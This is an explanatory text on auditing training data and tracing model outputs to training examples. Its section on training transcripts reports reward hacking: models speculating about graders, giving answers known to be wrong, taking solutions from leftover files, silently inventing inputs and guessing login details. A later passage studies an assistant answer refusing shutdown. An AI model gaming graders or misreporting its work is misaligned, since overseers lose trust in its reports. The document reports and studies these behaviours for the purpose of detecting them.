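Duplicates give some material extra weight in training, and they spoil a held-out test if one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Reading a sample is a poor way to find them. Suppose every row in a dataset of 940,000 has exactly one copy, so half the data is redundant. A random sample of 1,000 rows would contain 0.53 matching pairs on average, and 59% of such samples would contain none. A program that sorts the rows will find every exact copy.

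### Random, stratified and targeted samples

Tülu 3 is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 together with its training data. The post-training data holds about 940,000 prompts. Only 220 of them concern the model's identity, and these taught it to give its own name and developer. The formulas for rare properties show how likely a reader is to come across them:

- share of identity prompts: f = 220 / 940,000 = 0.023%
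- chance that 1,000 random rows contain none: (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 79%
- rows needed for a 95% chance of seeing one: ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 12,800

At a minute per row, one person would need more than five working weeks to read 12,800 rows. The reader could easily overlook a single odd prompt among them, and would have to read about 20,000 rows for a 95% chance of seeing at least two.

A stratified sample, which takes a fixed number of rows from each source, does much better here. Post-training data usually comes from many separate datasets, and the public version of Tülu 3's data records the source of each row. With 20 sources, 50 rows from each would make the same total of 1,000. If the identity prompts were a source of their own, the sample would contain 50 of them.

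Small sources are heavily overrepresented in such a sample, so the reader has to correct for this when estimating how common something is overall:

overall share = Σₛ Wₛ qₛ,

where Wₛ is the fraction of the whole dataset that comes from source s, and qₛ is the share of the sampled rows from s that have the property. Identity prompts would make up 5% of the sample but still only 0.02% of the estimate. The price is less precision about the large sources. If 5 of the 50 rows from a large source are faulty, the Wilson interval for that source runs from 4% to 21%. Stratifying also only helps when the recorded sources happen to separate the unusual rows from the others. Had the developers scattered the 220 prompts through a large collection of ordinary chats, the reader would be little better off than with a random sample.

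In a targeted sample, the reader picks rows that seem likely to have a particular property. Searching for "who are you" and similar phrases would probably find most of the identity prompts in seconds, but someone has to suspect that they exist first. The share of faulty rows in a targeted sample also can't be used to estimate the share in the rest of the data. Reading some random rows that the search left out helps to estimate how much it missed.

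### Examples that are hard to learn

A reader who doesn't know what to search for can let a model choose the rows. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, do this with a record of how training went. A network usually passes through its training data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each epoch e, the researchers note the probability pₑ that the network gives to an example's recorded label. Over E epochs, they calculate two numbers for the example:

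confidence μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability σ = √((1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²)

Here are three invented examples with five epochs each.

| Probability of the recorded label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.07 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

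Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a map of the dataset. Most examples are easy to learn. For those in the hard-to-learn corner, the network consistently gives the recorded label a low probability. One possible reason is that the label is wrong.

To test this, the researchers took WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense. They reversed the labels of 1% of the examples, choosing only easy ones, and trained the network again. The reversed examples moved towards low confidence, and a simple classifier using only confidence could separate them perfectly from the untouched examples.

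The researchers next ran this classifier on the original data. It flagged only 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the recorded labels.

| Dataset | Flagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged examples that were mislabelled or ambiguous |
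|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The flagged examples are worth reading, but there are so many more unflagged ones that they may contain more faulty examples in total. In SNLI, 76% of the 15,000 flagged examples is about 11,000 faulty ones, while 4% of the 485,000 unflagged examples is about 19,000. In WinoGrande, the classifier found about 20 faulty examples and missed roughly 5,000. The 4% comes from only 50 examples, so the 19,000 could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 65,000. Even so, the method is much better at finding some faulty examples than at finding all of them. This may be because the classifier learned from reversed labels on easy examples, which are the most obvious kind of error.

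Discarding every hard-to-learn example would also be a mistake. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a network on only the hardest third of WinoGrande, it scored 87.2% on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 85.6% for a random third, 86.0% for the full dataset and 87.6% for the most variable third. Most low-confidence examples in WinoGrande must therefore be difficult questions with usable labels. Easy examples are useful too. With only the most variable 17% of the data, the network did no better than chance until the researchers replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

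### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Dataset cartography ranks examples but doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) builds on earlier methods to do both. Its method works with any model that gives a probability for each class, and needs only those probabilities and the recorded labels.

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and record the probabilities it gives, so that no model judges an example it has trained on.
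2. For each class j, average the probability of j over all examples with the label j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. This is the example's likely true class. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each combination of recorded label and likely true class. Scale the counts so that each label has its original total.
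5. Add up the counts in which the two classes differ. If the total is k, flag the k examples with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus that of the most probable other class.

The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the average is 90% for cats and 70% for dogs. A photograph labelled "cat" with a 75% probability of being a dog counts as a likely dog. A photograph labelled "dog" with an 80% probability of being a cat counts as neither, because 80% is below the average for cats.

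Now suppose there are 600 photographs labelled "cat" and 400 labelled "dog".

| Recorded label | Likely cats | Likely dogs | Likely cats after scaling | Likely dogs after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (600) | 480 | 20 | 576 | 24 |
| Dog (400) | 16 | 304 | 20 | 380 |

The estimate is 24 + 20 = 44 wrong labels, or 4.4%, and a person would check the 44 photographs with the lowest margins.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This allows for people confusing leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but it leaves out image quality, even though a blurred photo of a leopard is surely easier to mislabel than a sharp one.

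### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten datasets that researchers use to compare models. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they looked at a random sample of them. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

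| Dataset | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Wrong labels in the dataset, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
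| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate of 3.3% is a minimum, because nobody checked the examples that the method had not flagged. But some of the labels counted as errors may not be clearly wrong. For 552 of the 725 IMDB film reviews, no answer had a majority among the workers, so the reviews may simply have been mixed. On ImageNet, a majority preferred the suggested label for 1,428 of the 2,916 photographs and thought that both labels applied to another 597. If only labels with a clear replacement are counted, the error rate is 2.9% for ImageNet and 0.7% for IMDB.

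About half of the flagged labels were correct, so deleting everything the method flags would remove unusual but correct examples that a model needs to learn the full range of a class. The false alarms included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a runway seen from an aeroplane's cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning picks out and those that people recognise. Even when all five workers agreed on a new label, it was sometimes wrong.

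Wrong labels in test sets can also help show what models have learned. On test examples whose labels people had corrected, larger networks gave the original wrong label more often than smaller networks did, and the right one less often. The networks had probably learned consistent labelling mistakes from their training data, and a test set with the same mistakes counts those wrong answers as correct. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet, but if the proportion of mislabelled examples rose by just 6%, the smaller ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

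Consistent labeling mistakes are the hardest for confident learning to find. The method flags a label when the model predicts a different one, but a model that has learned a mistake from many similar examples will predict the same wrong label. The expert review of ImageNet errors could not find such mistakes either.

### Training on part of the input

A model can also learn the wrong rule from a dataset in which every label is right. For SNLI, paid workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that was false. Most of these pairs look fine when read one at a time, but the workers fell into habits. A quick way to write a false sentence is to deny something, so words like "nobody" became a sign that the label was "false".

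A partial-input test finds such leaks without requiring the analyst to guess which words to look for. The analyst removes a part of each input that should be necessary for answering, trains a model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on held-out data. If the model is more accurate than always giving the most common answer, the remaining input contains clues to some of the answers.

Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran this test in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). They removed the first sentence of each pair and trained a simple program that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. A program that recognised half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%.

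Adam Poliak and colleagues tried the same idea on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), on six of the ten, a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair did better than always guessing the most common answer. The rule that ranked X-ray patients only by their hospital was a test of the same kind.

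A dataset can still contain leaks even if a model given only part of the input does no better than always guessing the most common answer. A stronger model might find a leak that a simple one misses. Some shortcuts also require the whole input. The word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues studied requires comparing two sentences, so a test that removes one of them can't detect it.

A positive result shows that a shortcut was available, but doesn't show that a particular model learned to use it. To check, an analyst can keep the second sentence and replace the first with one that changes the correct answer. A model that relies mostly on the second sentence will tend to repeat its old answer.

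Leaks are also a reason to read some examples from the easy-to-learn region of a dataset map. If one word gives away the answer, a network will quickly become confident about the example, so a reader who looks only at low-confidence examples will miss it.

### Text from the web

Unlike the datasets discussed so far, the text that language models first train on mostly has no labels, and there is too much of it for anyone to read more than a tiny fraction. A small, well-chosen sample can still reveal serious problems. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues examined 205 collections of web text, each in a particular language or pair of languages, from five widely used multilingual datasets. Volunteers read about 100 lines from each and recorded whether the text was real language, whether it was in the right language and, for translations, whether the two sides matched.

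At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The worst problems were in languages with little text online. A random sample of a whole multilingual dataset would have come mostly from languages with a lot of text and probably looked fine. A sample of 100 lines per collection was plenty here, because if none of 100 random lines is usable, the Wilson interval for the usable share lies below 4%. People who didn't speak the language could spot many of the faults.

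Other questions need a count over the whole dataset. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, presents software for counting and searching very large text collections, along with 16 ready-made analyses. The researchers ran it on ten collections and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open dataset for training language models, were duplicates. They also found questions from well-known tests in the training text, so a high score on those tests may partly reflect memory.

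Scanning terabytes of text for each new phrase is slow, so *Infini-gram* (2024), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, prepares an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the order is:

| Place in the index | Position in the text | Words from that position on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | cat sat on the mat |
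| 2 | 6 | mat |
| 3 | 4 | on the mat |
| 4 | 3 | sat on the mat |
| 5 | 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | 5 | the mat |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, 5 and 6, and calculates 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the list, so even an index of five trillion entries needs only about 43 steps. Liu and colleagues built indexes of this size, in which counting a phrase takes a fraction of a second. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index that is less than half the size of the text.

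These searches match exact wording, so they would miss an identity prompt phrased in a way the analyst had not thought of. They also count pages that deny a claim along with pages that make it, so it helps to read a random sample of the matches before drawing conclusions from their number.

Reader models can sort text by meaning, but running a large one on trillions of words is expensive. To build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset released in 2024, developers had a language model grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades and ran it on all the pages. Any bias in the original grades passes to the small model and then to the choice of training data, so people need to check a sample of those grades. Developers of the leading models in 2026 also filter their data with programs. Anthropic lists deduplication and automatic classification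 among the methods it used for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Transcripts of a model's own training

Some training data is generated during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Transcripts of the attempts show how the model earned its scores, including any reward hacking, in which the model exploits a way of scoring well that the developers did not intend.

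Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of Claude Opus 4.8's training. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarised them recursively, which for a long text means summarising its parts and then summarising those summaries. It also rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

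In roughly 0.1% of the training sessions, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had already shown to be wrong. In one task from early in training, it had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of telling the user, it supposed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and considered what answer that grader would accept. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such explicit speculation in the finished model.

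The review also found sessions in which the model recovered the correct solution from files left on the computer, or invented missing inputs without saying so. It found no sign that the model was pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

A person who read 100 random transcripts would probably have missed something this rare, so the reader model was essential. With several hundred thousand transcripts, the sampling error is only about 0.01 percentage points. Errors by the reader model are a bigger concern. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in 2,000, half of the 0.1% would be false alarms. Anthropic says the speculation has increased, but its only comparison is with what its staff had noticed informally in earlier models.

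Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives some evidence of how much such a reader model misses. In a test, the automated review used while training Claude Mythos Preview detected about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. This is a share of the different hacks that Anthropic tried, not of all the sessions in which hacking occurs. In a separate test, Opus 4.7 rated transcripts slightly more favourably when told that Claude had written them, by at most 0.4 points out of ten. That is too small to hide anything blatant, but it could affect borderline cases.

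Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, thought about graders somewhat more than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic found this by examining the model's internals, which indicated that the model almost never put such thoughts into words, so someone reading its transcripts would have missed nearly all of them. These thoughts were most common in tasks whose graders could be exploited.

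In September, Anthropic reported that some of the computer tasks used to train Claude Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. Similar reward hacking then appeared in computer tasks outside the training. Anthropic checked every task environment of this type and removed the faulty ones from future training. The model also mentioned graders more often in coding tasks than in tasks designed to test its values. An overall rate like 0.1% therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and models can be compared fairly only on the same tasks.

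### When the training data is secret

Almost all of these methods require access to the data. Anyone can use them on Tülu 3 or on the public test sets, but only the developer's staff and people they give access to can use them on the leading commercial models. Anthropic describes the training data of its 2026 models as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

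EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The official template covers the types of data and the names of the main sources. Such a summary can help a reader notice that a whole category is missing, but it contains no rows to sample and would not show 220 unusual prompts.

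Outsiders can search public web crawls that probably overlap with a commercial model's secret pretraining data, though they can't tell which pages the developer kept. They have no comparable substitute for the private post-training data or the training transcripts, so if they suspect the model learned something odd from those, they have to test its behaviour instead.

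## Tracing an answer back to training examples

Someone who has the training data can also try to find which examples led the model to produce a particular output. Researchers call this data attribution. They usually define an example's influence as how the output would change if the model were trained without it.

The most direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining. The analyst removes example z, trains a second model in the same way, and compares the two:

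effect of removing z = L(test; θ₋z) − L(test; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters learned from all the data, θ₋z for those learned without z, and L(test; θ) for the loss on the output being traced. A language model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text. A positive effect therefore means that including z in the training data made the output more likely.

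In linear regression, Cook's distance measures the effect of deleting each example, and a single fit is enough to calculate it for all of them. Neural networks have no equivalent exact formula, so measuring this effect exactly for each of n examples requires retraining the model n times. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced answers back to 365 million passages of web text. Retraining their model even once would have taken a lot of computation.

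Even with unlimited computing power, the results would need careful interpretation. If a thousand pages include the fact that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page scores close to zero even though the model learned the fact from these pages. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one example.

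### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example z without retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this old statistical tool to neural networks. They calculate how the best parameters would change if z were given slightly more weight in training, rather than removed.

1. Training picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; θ). The gradient ∇R(θ) lists the slope of R with respect to each parameter, and at the minimum every slope is zero.
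2. Now z gets a small extra weight ε, and the best parameters move to θ + Δ. The slopes must be zero there too: ∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z; θ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small move, ∇R(θ + Δ) is close to HΔ. H, called the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of R, which describe how quickly the slopes change. The other term is close to ε∇L(z; θ).
4. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the loss on the test output by ∇L(test)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z:

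I(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z amounts to giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −I/n.

A very small model shows the formula at work. Suppose a model predicts the same price for every house and learns from 100 houses, with the loss ½(θ − price)². The best θ is the average price, say 200 (in thousands). The gradient for a house is θ − price, and H is 1. Take a training house that cost 400 and a test house that cost 180:

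- ∇L(train) = 200 − 400 = −200
- ∇L(test) = 200 − 180 = 20
- I = −20 × 1 × (−200) = 4,000
- estimated effect of removal = −4,000/100 = −40

Without the expensive house, the average is 197.98 and the test loss falls from 200 to 161.6. The true effect is therefore −38.4, close to the estimate.

An example gets a high score if the model fits it badly, because its gradient is then large. It also gets a high score if it pulls the parameters in a direction that the other examples barely resist, with H measuring that resistance. The calculation uses the model's weights, since every gradient depends on them, but it doesn't require understanding what any weight does.

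The main practical difficulty is the size of H. The pneumonia network has seven million parameters, so H would have about 48 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing H out by using a technique that directly computes the product of H and a list of numbers. They calculate H⁻¹∇L(test) once for each test output. For each training example, they then only have to compute its gradient and take the dot product of the two.

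### Finding the examples behind a mistake

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. The correlation was still 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training, even though this case breaks the assumptions of the derivation.

The researchers also planted a fault to test whether influence scores could be used to trace it. They used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon return to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving three returns among four children. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set. It was a logistic regression, so anyone could read its 127 coefficients, but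 this was little help because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. The influence scores for a misclassified child showed that each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

Influence scores can also distinguish models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two image classifiers recognised the same photograph of a clownfish. One relied on training images with similar pixels, while the other, a deep network, had learned the distinctive look of clownfish. Some of the training images that helped the deep network most were photographs of dogs.

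The strongest evidence that the scores can predict how training data affects a model came from using them to change the data. Koh and Liang used a version of the formula to find changes to a training photograph, too small to see, that should push the network towards a mistake on a particular test photograph. They made the changes and retrained the network's last layer. For 335 of 591 test photographs, altering one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough to reverse the network's answer.

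### Datamodels and TRAK

Removing examples one at a time misses the effect of duplicates, and influence functions inherit this weakness. Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, deal with it by removing many examples at once. The analyst draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records every model's output for the same test question. A regression then predicts the output from the contents of the subset:

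output ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ · (1 if example i is in the subset, 0 otherwise)

The weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of example i. Suppose documents A and B both state a fact, and a model answers correctly if it was trained on at least one of them. If the four combinations are equally common, the best fit is b = 0.25 with a weight of 0.5 for each document.

| Documents in the subset | Output (1 = correct) | Prediction of the regression |
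|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |

Leave-one-out retraining would give each document a score of zero, since the model is still trained on the other. The regression gives them equal credit, and the analyst can check the regression by using it to predict the outputs of models trained on new subsets. But a datamodel may need a very large number of training runs, which rules it out for large language models.

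TRAK, from Sung Min Park and colleagues (2023), replaces most of these runs with a calculation on gradients. It reduces each example's gradient to a shorter list of numbers, each a random combination of the gradient's entries. It then compares the lists using a formula much like the influence function, with a table built from the training gradients in place of H.

TRAK did well in small tests but poorly in a large one. Chang and colleagues used it to search for sentences that state a given fact, and scored it by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the first correct sentence in its list. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates for each fact, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million candidate sentences.

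### Text that resembles an answer

Text matching doesn't need gradients. OLMoTrace (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of words of training text for passages that repeat parts of a model's answer word for word. It is fast because it uses the same kind of index as Infini-gram. Other tools use BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

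A match proves that the words were in the training text, which helps with spotting copied passages or checking where a claim might have come from. But the model might have given the same answer without the matching document, because the same phrase may appear in hundreds of other documents or the model may have put it together from unrelated material. A document can also affect an answer without sharing any distinctive words with it.

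### Results on language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere extended influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work had 300 million. They approximated H with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and so splits one large table into smaller ones.

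One of Grosse and colleagues' queries was an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's lonely computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another influential text described a man close to death in a desert. They concluded that the assistant was imitating characters from its training text rather than planning to protect itself.

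That reading is plausible, but the calculation supports it only indirectly. The influence scores described the model before the further training that turned it into an assistant. The researchers could also search only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some sequences with even more influence.

Influence was usually spread over many texts, so ordinary answers did not seem to come from a few memorised passages. Surprisingly, a training text had noticeable influence only if the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" would have almost no influence on how the model completes "The capital of France is".

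Chang and colleagues tested whether influential texts are the ones a person would cite as a source. Their eight-billion-parameter model was trained on 160 billion tokens (words and parts of words). They searched all the training passages for each of 5,415 prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". Their method, TrackStar, is related to TRAK and scales every gradient to the same length so that long, irrelevant passages no longer dominate the results. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, which finds texts with similar embeddings.

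One test of each method was whether any of its top ten passages stated the fact. Another test measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the finished model was given one extra training step on each of those passages.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
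| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that did most to make the model give the answer therefore often did not state it. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for those TrackStar chose.

Many of the influential passages seem to have helped the model learn what kind of answer to give. For a prompt about where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the correct answer was Addis Ababa. The top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have inferred Ethiopia from the name. Other results look like noise, such as a podcast announcement about comics that was the top passage for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded.

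The measure of influence in this experiment favours methods like TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step is roughly a product of gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. Adding a step at the end of training also differs from leaving a passage out at the start. But the Wikipedia result doesn't depend on choosing between search methods, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns each fact only from sentences that state it. The gap was smaller for larger models and after more training, when TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often.

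### Whether the estimates match retraining

Influence functions are derived by assuming that training has reached a single best set of parameters. This is rarely true of deep networks, because many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates across several datasets and network designs, and found them fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on factors such as the network's width and the choice of test example.

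*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence-function estimates and the results of retraining into five parts to find its causes.

| Source of the gap | What happens |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Retraining starts from random parameters, while the estimate starts from the finished model |
| Damping | Analysts add a term to H so that they can invert it, which holds the parameters near their current values |
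| Unfinished training | Retraining changes the model partly because it continues to fit all the other examples |
| Straight-line approximation | The formula treats the effect of a change in weight as proportional to the change |
| Numerical error | Analysts can only approximate the product with H⁻¹ |

The starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the gap. For most networks, the straight-line approximation and numerical error together contributed at most a tenth as much. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions accurately estimate a different effect, namely how the output would change if we adjusted the finished model to give this example less weight while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values.

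This is a good defence of the calculation, but it limits what users can conclude. The scores are still useful for choosing which training examples to inspect, as with the four children, but they can't support the claim that a deep network would have answered differently if it had never seen a particular example. Grosse and colleagues accept this limit for their own results, and expect the scores to miss cases where a model reorganises during training.

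Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions did poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blame approximation errors and uncertain convergence, but also the definition itself, because changing the parameters does not necessarily change the model's behaviour.

Newer methods try to follow an example's effect throughout training. They must account for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example's gradient also affects later updates. In 2026, Junwei Deng and colleagues published a method that accounts for these averages.

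In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked this method against real retraining. They briefly trained three language models further on 512 passages of 128 tokens each. They repeated that training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. For GPT-2, a small model (124 million parameters), the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.845, compared with 0.833 for a competing method called MAGIC.

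Those are strong results for leave-one-out effects, but the training run lasted only 16 steps and used about 65,000 tokens, compared with 160 billion for Chang's model. The largest model in the accuracy test had seven billion parameters, although Liu and colleagues also ran simpler attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model. Researchers can now calculate scores for models far larger than those on which they have checked the scores' accuracy.

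### When attribution methods disagree

If retraining takes too much compute, agreement between independent methods would be somewhat reassuring. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's intermediate values, embeddings from an outside model, and shared words.

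Methods from the same family agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents, but methods from different families agreed very little. Rankings from gradients and from outside embeddings were almost unrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on embeddings.

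Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the families capture different aspects of influence and that analysts should combine them. But they did not compare any of the rankings with retraining, so some families may be wrong. They read the top documents and found that BM25 often matched standard phrases in the instructions, while gradients and embeddings were more likely to group examples that called for the same kind of response. Shared words are therefore a weak guide to the sources of behaviour learned in post-training.

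Even the ranking of the methods depends on the test. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual procedure. They briefly train the model on its own output, once to make it more likely and once to make it less likely, then look for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two versions. This may work because H in the influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the training example and the test output doesn't change the result.

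Berdoz and colleagues compared methods by giving a small model one training step on each method's top ten texts together and measuring how much the probability of the model's output changed in either direction. On Wikipedia text, the average change was 78% for their method, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar, the same as for random texts. In Chang's experiment, TrackStar had easily beaten BM25. The results may differ because Berdoz and colleagues used whole generated sentences instead of short facts, counted falls in probability as well as rises, and left out TrackStar's adjustment for the type of question. They also ran a much better test, in which they removed the top texts and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the texts chosen by their method again had the largest effect, but they could run this test on only four outputs of a very small model.

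### Dropping documents and penalising tokens

If attribution finds the training text behind an unwanted behaviour, developers should be able to reduce it by changing that text. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients for many toxic passages and used influence functions to rank the training documents by how much each one promoted such text.

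Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining worked badly. Dropping up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among.

The high-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation that have nothing to do with toxicity. A score for a whole document also hides a few toxic words in a long harmless text. Coalson and colleagues made four changes:

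1. They subtracted the average gradient for non-toxic passages, so that text promoting both kinds of language no longer scored highly.
2. They scored each token separately. This is possible because the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens.
3. They took the tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with documents that contained many of them, and added the neighbouring tokens. They stopped at 2% of all tokens.
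4. They kept these tokens in the training data but reversed their effect, so that training made the model less likely to produce them:

loss = −Σ log P(other tokens) + λ Σ log P(selected tokens), with λ = 1

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model complete each prompt 25 times, and a classifier scored every completion from 0 to 1. The table shows each model's highest score per prompt, averaged over all prompts.

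| Model | Toxicity with ordinary training | Toxicity with IF-Guide | Perplexity with ordinary training | Perplexity with IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.101 | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.135 | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.118 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
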